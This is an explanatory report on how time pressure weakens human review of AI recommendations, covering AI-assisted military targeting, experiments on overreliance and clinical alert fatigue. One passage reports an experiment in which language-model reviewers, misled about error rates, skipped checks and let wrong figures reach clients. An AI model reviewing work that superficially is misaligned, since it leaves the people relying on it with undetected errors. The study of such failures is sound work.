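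The New York Times reported in December 2024 that officers often lacked the time or resources for some methods of estimating civilian casualties. The IDF (2025) acknowledged this for certain phases of the war, saying that such methods were not feasible then and that it did not violate the law. Three officers also told the newspaper that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF said that it knew of no such cases and that they would have breached its protocols.

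### The opening day of the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long officers had to review each target. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that planners had refined this set of targets for months and in some cases years, according to the Department of War's official account, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). He mentioned "hundreds of preplanned targets" in the opening attack alone.

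A staff can spend a year examining 1,000 targets and strike them all in one day. Calculating its review ceiling requires the number of reviewers and the number of cases they received during that year, including those they rejected, rather than the number of strikes on the last day. A long preparation also doesn't prove that anyone looked at a target recently. A building that was a barracks when an analyst approved it may have had a different use for years by the time of the strike.

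Part of the campaign was less predictable. According to later figures from Caine, published by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military installation, American forces struck 13,000 targets over 38 days. About 4,000 of them were dynamic targets, which appeared once aircraft were already in the air. Planners could have added some of the other 9,000 or so during the war, only days before the strike.

The queue model fits dynamic targets best, because they arrive unpredictably and may be gone if a decision takes too long. There were about 105 a day on average, or one every 14 minutes across the whole region. That rate seems manageable for a large headquarters, but dozens may have arrived together in some hours, and Caine's figures don't include the number of officers approving them.

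In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He does not say how long the windows were or distinguish dynamic targets from planned ones. He may well be right about dynamic targets, but the strike counts are not enough to confirm it.

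Maven's growing capacity is a better reason for concern. Manson reports in GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock and Maven ran at full capacity. The most time they could spend on each target, on average, would fall from 29 minutes to less than six. Real workloads may be far below capacity, and the military may have added reviewers. If it did not, using the added capacity would reduce the time available to review each target.

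### What it means that a human decides

US commanders answer concerns about speed by saying that a person makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March, DefenseScoop reported. He said at a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

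If Cooper is right, no software launched an attack on its own authority, and every strike had a person who could have refused it and can be held responsible. That would rule out the fully automatic war that many critics fear most. But his statement would be true whether officers reviewed each target for two hours or approved one every 3.6 seconds, and it doesn't cover what evidence they saw or how often they refused. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired General David Petraeus believes a human made the final call even on the strike that hit a school in Minab.

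Pentagon policy doesn't specify how much review is enough. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik objects that the directive doesn't define judgement, so an operator who had only scanned a recommendation before authorising it could comply. A fixed definition would be hard to write because an incoming missile and a house need different amounts of review. That is a good reason to vary the standard by type of target, but it doesn't justify leaving the standard undefined for all of them.

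Manson makes a similar complaint in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She says the assurance that a human made the decision is "not sufficient", and wants to know how short the decision cycles have become and whether officers had enough time. The Pentagon could partly answer her, without revealing how Maven works, by releasing the number of officers who reviewed targets on a given day of the war, the hours they worked and the number of cases they received. Those figures would be enough to calculate the most time officers could have spent on each case.

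## What people miss when they have less time

Staffing figures would show how much time officers had for each case, but not how many mistakes they missed. In real operations, nobody may ever learn which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters choose the recommendations, so they know which ones are wrong and can count how many more errors people miss when given less time.

### Why faster decisions are less accurate

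Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of the evidence. Each answer has a threshold, and the person decides when the total reaches one of them. On average the total drifts towards the right answer, but noise pushes it in both directions. Someone in a hurry sets the thresholds closer together, so the total reaches one sooner, but noise is more likely to have carried it to the wrong one.

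Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas that, for a person who starts midway between the thresholds, reduce to:

- Error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2*az*/*σ*²))
- Mean decision time = (*z*/*a*) × tanh(*az*/*σ*²)

Here *a* is the average rate at which evidence builds up, *σ* is the noise, and *z* is the distance from the starting point to either threshold. With *a* and *σ* both at 1, a threshold of 1 gives a mean decision time of 0.76 units and an error rate of 12%. Halving the threshold to 0.5 cuts the mean time to 0.23 units and raises the error rate to 27%. Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the error rate to 2% but raises the mean time to 1.93 units. A given cut in time therefore adds fewer errors for a reviewer who has plenty of time than for one who is already hurrying.

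A person who has seen an AI's answer may no longer start from a neutral position, and in the model the total then starts closer to that answer. The starting point *x* is negative when it lies on the side of the wrong answer. With *a* and *σ* set to 1, the error rate is (exp(−2*x*) − exp(−2*z*))/(exp(2*z*) − exp(−2*z*)).

Suppose the AI is wrong and the reviewer starts 0.25 towards its answer. The reviewer accepts the wrong answer 21% of the time with a threshold of 1, and 54% of the time with a threshold of 0.5. The reviewer trusts the AI equally in both cases, but the 0.25 head start covers a quarter of the distance to the higher threshold and half the distance to the lower one.

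| Threshold | Mean time without advice | Errors without advice | Errors when the AI is wrong | Errors when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% | 54% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative and were not measured from real reviewers. Psychologists designed the model for quick choices that take less than about 1.5 seconds on average, according to *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*. An officer who opens a file and phones a colleague is doing something more complicated. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports patterns that the standard version of the model doesn't fit, even for quick choices.

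The model shows why trusting a good system can be reasonable and still defeat the purpose of review. With a threshold of 1, a reviewer decides once they are 88% sure. A reviewer who correctly believes that a system is right 90% of the time is already that sure before opening the case, and so has no reason to look. To catch the 10% of cases the system gets wrong, an organisation has to ask reviewers for more certainty than the system's record gives them, and reaching that certainty takes time.

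### Experiments with wrong recommendations

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but poorer one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. To create time pressure, the researchers used a clock that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, although people could still answer after that.

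In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clock. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of poorer or wrong recommendations that people followed, so the figures include some choices that were acceptable but not the best. Those choices earned half marks for accuracy.

| Condition | Time per puzzle, without and with the clock | Accuracy, without and with the clock | Overreliance, without and with the clock |
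|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 and 44 seconds | 66% and 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 and 41 seconds | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 and 55 seconds | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |

When advice came first, time pressure nearly doubled people's speed and raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only three points. A manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy would think time pressure had done almost no harm.

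A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps explain how this can happen. A person with an AI adviser reaches the right answer in three situations: both are right, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, or the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. Suppose the person alone is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. Overall accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.048 + 0.108, or 87.6%.

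Now suppose a deadline makes the person switch 80% of the time in both situations. Accuracy rises slightly, to 88%, because the AI is usually right. But the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the person detects, falls from 48% to 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show that overall accuracy can improve while human review becomes much less effective.

Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the clock on and off every five minutes. When advice came first, overreliance was 56% with the clock and 51% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). The difference was probably small because people who had worked with the clock kept working in much the same way after it was switched off. If reviewers in real jobs do the same, relaxing a deadline may not restore careful review straight away. The session lasted only 20 minutes,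 so it doesn't show how long the habit would last.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Their 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but its predictions in the test were right only 58% of the time. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had deliberately reversed a correct prediction. Participants accepted 52% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. Each person saw only two such cases at each time limit, and the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a 27-point fall in acceptance.

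Two more experiments suggest that people catch fewer errors when they have less time to judge advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). The same paper describes a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure made people perform worse with or without the automated aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards.

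An earlier luggage experiment recorded how much of each bag people looked at. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, covered the X-ray images so that 45 novices had to uncover them piece by piece with a mouse. Those with five seconds detected weapons less well than those with ten, and they uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. A screener can stop after finding a knife, but has to search the whole bag to be sure there isn't one. A deadline therefore shortens searches most when they find nothing. An officer looking for evidence that a building is not a military target has a similar problem.

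*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a more extreme example of reviewers who didn't look, although they were apparently prompted language models, not people. When the reviewers believed that only 3% of drafts contained an error but the true share was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it. Trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes later, because the experiment assumed that each missed error would add 600 minutes.

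### Professionals under time pressure

Most of these participants were not experts, and people who do a job every day might resist wrong advice better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown, and the software blurred the image after 7.5 seconds.

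The AI made people's estimates more accurate on average. The countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked without the AI. When they used the AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), people changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong AI advice, while right advice was followed by a correction in only 29. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some people may have changed their minds between the two rounds for reasons other than the advice.

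There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. Those made under time pressure missed the truth by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 for the others, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that the countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its answer. Experts in a hurry therefore relied on the AI more, but the experiment doesn't show that this led them to accept its errors more often.

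Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. In the hardest cases, an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked. But participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with the shorter deadline (71 instead of 73, on a scale from −100 to 100) and with the AI (69 instead of 75).

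Reassuringly, four seconds did not make the officers noticeably more willing to attack. But the results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they are of little use in estimating how many errors officers would catch. Officers could also have attacked more often in the wrong cases and less often in the right ones without changing the total number of attacks.

### Where the results conflict

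The clearest negative result is that time pressure did not significantly increase people's acceptance of an automated system's errors in a face-matching experiment. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated recognition system's answer, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They did so in 17.7% of cases after viewing the photographs for two seconds and in 14.8% after ten seconds.

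The experiment was not well suited to finding such an increase, because the system made only two errors at each time limit. When it was wrong, its advice cut the share of correct answers by 44% after a two-second view and by 31% after ten seconds. The larger drop after two seconds is consistent with an effect of time pressure, but it could be due to chance. Confidence made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, while those who had been definite switched 7% of the time.

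In Cao, Gomez and Huang's *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), participants first studied a case and answered it, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Giving them more time for the final answer made them more likely to follow the AI. The effect of having more time to study the case depended on the task.

These results are easier to reconcile if people under time pressure tend to stay with whichever answer they have first. When the AI's answer comes first, a deadline leaves less time to move away from it. When people have already answered, a short deadline for the final decision leaves less time to reconsider, so they keep their own answer whether it is right or wrong. A deadline on their initial study of the problem can instead leave them less sure of their answer and readier to give it up. The experiments used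 different tasks, so this explanation remains tentative.

Slower decisions aren't always more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often. People who take longer may be struggling with a case, which may make them welcome any answer.

Studies of radiologists who read scans without AI advice also conflict. In a pilot study, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they read faster.

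Records of routine work don't show radiologists making more errors when they spend less time on a scan. In a comparison described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes each on 27 CT scans with reporting errors and 25.0 minutes each on scans without them. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports that scans with errors took longer to interpret, though radiologists also made those errors on busier shifts.

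The most likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer and also cause more mistakes. The slowest readings in a hospital's records may therefore contain the most errors, even if hurrying makes errors more likely on every scan. The pilot study was tiny, but it is better evidence about the effect of speed because the researchers changed the speed themselves. A manager who finds more errors in slow reviews has no good reason to conclude that reviewers should work faster.

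### Interfaces that make people think first

One remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues write that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance this way. In Swaroop and colleagues' own larger experiment, people under time pressure followed 44% of poorer or wrong recommendations when they answered first and 59% when they saw the advice first. Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 and did not significantly improve accuracy. The extra time is worthwhile if the AI's errors are much more harmful than the person's, but not if all mistakes matter equally.

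Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation can also make them ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues warn that someone who has already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the recommendation. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, all the participants answered first. Their final answers were right 78% to 80% of the time, but accepting every AI verdict would have scored 92.3%. They rejected many correct verdicts and still accepted some wrong ones. They also had to make the final decision without seeing the photographs again, which would be a poor design for a real system.

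Slowing down only some people may be enough. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied on the AI more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the first group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The second group was about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice first. People's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted which group they would belong to in the second half, so software could in principle adapt to each user. But the researchers looked for these differences after the experiment, and nobody has yet shown that such an adaptive interface works.

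Another approach is to make people wait. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment couldn't move to the next case until their time ran out, so the longer limits acted as an enforced delay. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 seconds reduced overreliance on the reversed predictions without making people noticeably more likely to reject the rest of the AI's advice. But 15 extra seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds more than four hours of work, and some reviewers will not use the extra time to think about the case.

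Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose giving more time to cases where the AI is less confident. Suppose reviewers have an average of 15 seconds per case and the AI is confident about 70% of cases. If they spend 10 seconds on each of those, they have nearly 27 seconds for each of the others. The proposal works only if the AI's confidence reliably tracks its accuracy. Cases where the AI is confident but wrong would get the least time, and reviewers may also be least likely to question the AI on them.

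A more thorough change is to stop showing the reviewer the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* argues for combining human and AI judgements made separately. If the person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer in only 2% of cases. They will disagree in 26% of cases, which a second reviewer can examine.

In practice, the same cases are often hard for both people and software, so they will share more errors than this. Rosbach and colleagues found that when the AI's wrong estimate was close to an expert's wrong estimate, the expert gave it more weight and felt more confident. Independent judgements prevent that false reassurance, but they require one person to do the whole task without help and another to settle every disagreement, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

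## Clinical alerts and the cost of interruption

Hospitals have years of records of how busy professionals respond to warnings from software. Most concern medication alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or that the patient may be allergic to. By then the doctor has chosen a treatment, much like the people in the experiments who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Sepsis alerts, whose main purpose is to save time, can instead reach a clinician who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

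### How an alert works

An alert begins with data in a patient's electronic record, such as pulse, laboratory results and prescriptions. Medication software checks each new order against a set of rules. Sepsis software usually turns the data into a risk score. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US health-records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The model recalculates a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor receives an alert, either as a pop-up that interrupts their work or as a notice they can open later. They can act on it, dismiss it or leave it unanswered.

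A lower threshold catches more patients, and sooner, because a rising score reaches it earlier, but it also produces more false alerts. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have sepsis. The software detects 80% of those 20 patients and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. Staff then receive 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 14%. At three minutes per alert, staff spend 342 minutes on review, 294 of them on patients who don't have sepsis.

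| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% | 342 minutes |
| Software wrongly flags 5% instead of 10% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 195 minutes |
| Only 1% of patients have sepsis | 8 | 99 | 7% | 321 minutes |
| Lower threshold: detects 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% | 642 minutes |

Lowering the threshold identifies two more patients but adds five hours of review. Real hospitals face a similar tradeoff. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but fewer than 2% of all patients had it, so only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis.

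The alerts can still be worth the interruption. If each of the 16 true alerts brings treatment forward by an hour, together they prevent 16 hours of dangerous delay and take less than six hours of staff time. But doctors would have recognised some of those patients anyway, and staff would otherwise have spent that time caring for other patients. If staff dismissed all 114 alerts after three seconds each, they would finish in under six minutes, but the sepsis patients would gain nothing from the software.

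### What override rates show

Clinicians usually override medication alerts, meaning they dismiss the warning and place the order anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found rates between 46.2% and 96.2% for several kinds of medication alerts.

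These rates don't by themselves show negligence, because a doctor should dismiss false alerts. If 10 of every 100 alerts are correct, a careful doctor dismisses the 90 false ones and heeds the other 10. A careless doctor who dismisses 90 at random without reading any has the same 90% override rate but heeds, on average, only one correct alert.

Researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to read patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate, which helps separate bad alerts from bad review. But the share of appropriate overrides also depends on the quality of the alerts. Experts would judge 81 of the careless doctor's 90 overrides appropriate because most of the alerts were false. To know how well its staff review alerts, a hospital also needs the share of correct alerts that they heeded.

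Across the studies in the 2020 review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. The other figures below come from intensive care, as the review reports them.

| Alerts | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of judged overrides that were appropriate |
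|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug dose, intensive care | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drugs risky for older patients, intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors in intensive care overrode more of the kidney alerts than outpatient doctors did, and were usually right to do so. A manager who compared only the override rates would retrain the wrong group. By contrast, clinicians followed nearly all of the alerts for older patients, but most of their few overrides were mistakes.

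Inappropriately overriding an alert can harm patients. According to the review, intensive care patients had 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Sicker patients may have had both more inappropriate overrides and more injuries, so the overrides may not account for the whole difference.

Hospitals can reduce false alerts by removing trivial rules. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines primary-care practices that had screened their drug-interaction alerts to limit unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts. Experts reviewed a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not represent other clinicians' overrides.

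Clinicians also sometimes change a prescription after overriding an alert about it. According to HealthExec's trade-press summary of a study in the journal *JAMIA*, clinicians initially overrode 82% of alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned within 24 hours. Some may have dismissed the alert to finish what they were doing and dealt with the problem later, while others may have changed the drug for an unrelated reason. Experts judged 17% of the responses inappropriate.

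### Alert fatigue and repeated warnings

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop giving alerts proper attention because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones, but researchers seldom measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would distinguish clinicians who have grown tired of alerts from those who never trusted them, but nobody has yet validated the method, and experts would have to keep judging responses for months.

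Ray and colleagues also suggest that fatigue is more likely when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. The records in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* fit that pattern. In 2023, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. But allergy records are often wrong, and if nearly all the alerts were false, attentive clinicians would have overridden them at similar rates.

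In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of how alert fatigue develops. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or they may gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts in three and a half years.

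Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for those who received fewer. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, so hospitals could remove many of them without losing new information. The evidence on drug alerts was weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could not fall much further.

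Ancker and colleagues found no link between alert acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This doesn't contradict the experiments on time pressure, because yearly totals mostly reflect how much someone works, and a part-time doctor may be as rushed in each appointment as a full-time one. They also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, which counts against the idea that clinicians become less responsive to an alert simply because it is familiar.

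Hospitals may keep unhelpful alerts because administrators and clinicians judge them differently. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents. An alert can meet those criteria for years even if everyone dismisses it. Clinicians counted an alert as successful if it changed treatment and helped patients.

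### What dwell time can reveal

*Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure that requires no expert judges. Dwell time is the time between when an alert appears and when it is dismissed, and the researchers calculated it from existing software logs. The median was eight seconds for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts. Dwell times were shorter for the ten most frequent alerts than for alerts that appeared only once.

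*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured how long 1.2 million pop-up alerts stayed open at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26% in under two. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a clinician can read about 12 words in three seconds, but one of Duke's safety warnings, about blood products, is 30 words long.

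Such short times suggest, as Elias and colleagues acknowledge, that many clinicians closed the pop-up without reading it, but they do not prove it. Someone who has seen an alert fifty times can recognise it from its first few words. A doctor may also have considered the risk before ordering the drug. After Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median dwell time fell from ten seconds to six by the third month, which could mean that clinicians had learned the form or lost interest in it.

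Long dwell times are also inconclusive, because the log records how long an alert was on the screen but not whether anyone was looking at it. The longest dwell time in McDaniel and colleagues' data was 4,913 seconds, or 82 minutes, and the doctor had almost certainly gone to do something else.

Dwell time data from Duke showed that the median clinician spent only 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts. The burden was uneven, with 5% of clinicians seeing 41% of the alerts. Elias and colleagues conclude that the harm from alerts probably comes from interruption, which breaks a doctor's concentration and can contribute to mistakes such as placing an order for the wrong patient. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave the example of being asked to update a patient's resuscitation status just after opening the chart for another purpose.

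Designers can lengthen dwell time by making an alert harder to close. At Duke, inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a choice from a menu stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 for those that clinicians could accept with a click. Elias and colleagues recommend such steps for critical alerts, but they can also delay a correct decision. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that almost all the alerts it reviewed improved prescribing, but one that nearly blocked a risky drug combination delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Banks also have to decide whether to make easily dismissed pop-ups, such as Citigroup's trading warnings, harder to close.

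### Two sepsis systems

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases in this test, with a positive predictive value of 12%. About seven out of eight alerts were therefore false.

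Some of the correct alerts also came too late to help. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise that doctors were already worried. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

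Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025, and it outperformed the first version at all four. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, which is early enough to make a difference.

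The number of alerts is still a problem. The 13% to 26% figure counts each patient once, but the model keeps producing scores, so a patient can pass the threshold many times. If every alert is counted, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. At three minutes each, that is one to two hours of review per case. Silencing repeats for eight hours after each alert reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

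Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and accepted some delay to reduce false alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that, after feedback from clinicians, the system waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. It detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The 38% isn't strictly comparable with the Epic figures, because it depends on clinicians' judgements after seeing the alert, and automation bias could have raised it. Still, a system has a much better chance of helping if clinicians respond to its alerts.

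A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used TREWS found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, although some later articles call it a trial.

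A difference of that size could arise even if quick confirmation had no effect on deaths. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while 40 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. About 13% of the promptly confirmed patients would die, compared with 16% of the others, purely because the first group contains a larger share of obvious cases. Well-staffed wards may also both answer alerts sooner and give better care. Adjustment can remove the effect of recorded differences, but a doctor's uncertainty or a difficult night on the ward may not be recorded.

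Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Figures on deaths and on how many people without sepsis received antibiotics would make it stronger evidence of benefit.

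### The dispute over the one-hour target

Doctors disagree about how much an hour's delay in treating sepsis matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative and 10% of patients would otherwise die, an hour's delay means four extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

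In the example at the start of this section, treating 16 patients an hour sooner would then prevent 0.064 deaths per 1,000 patients screened, or one death for every 89 hours of alert review. Saving a life is well worth 89 hours of review, but those hours would also include about 1,500 false alerts. If a strict deadline led doctors to treat patients before investigating, many patients with false alerts would receive antibiotics they didn't need, which could cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. The four-hour pneumonia rule raises the same concern.

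The 4% figure also comes from observational research, so it has the same weakness as the TREWS result. Patients with unclear symptoms may wait longer for antibiotics and also be more likely to die for other reasons, which would exaggerate the benefit of speed. Doctors also often treat the sickest patients first, which can make the benefit look smaller than it is.

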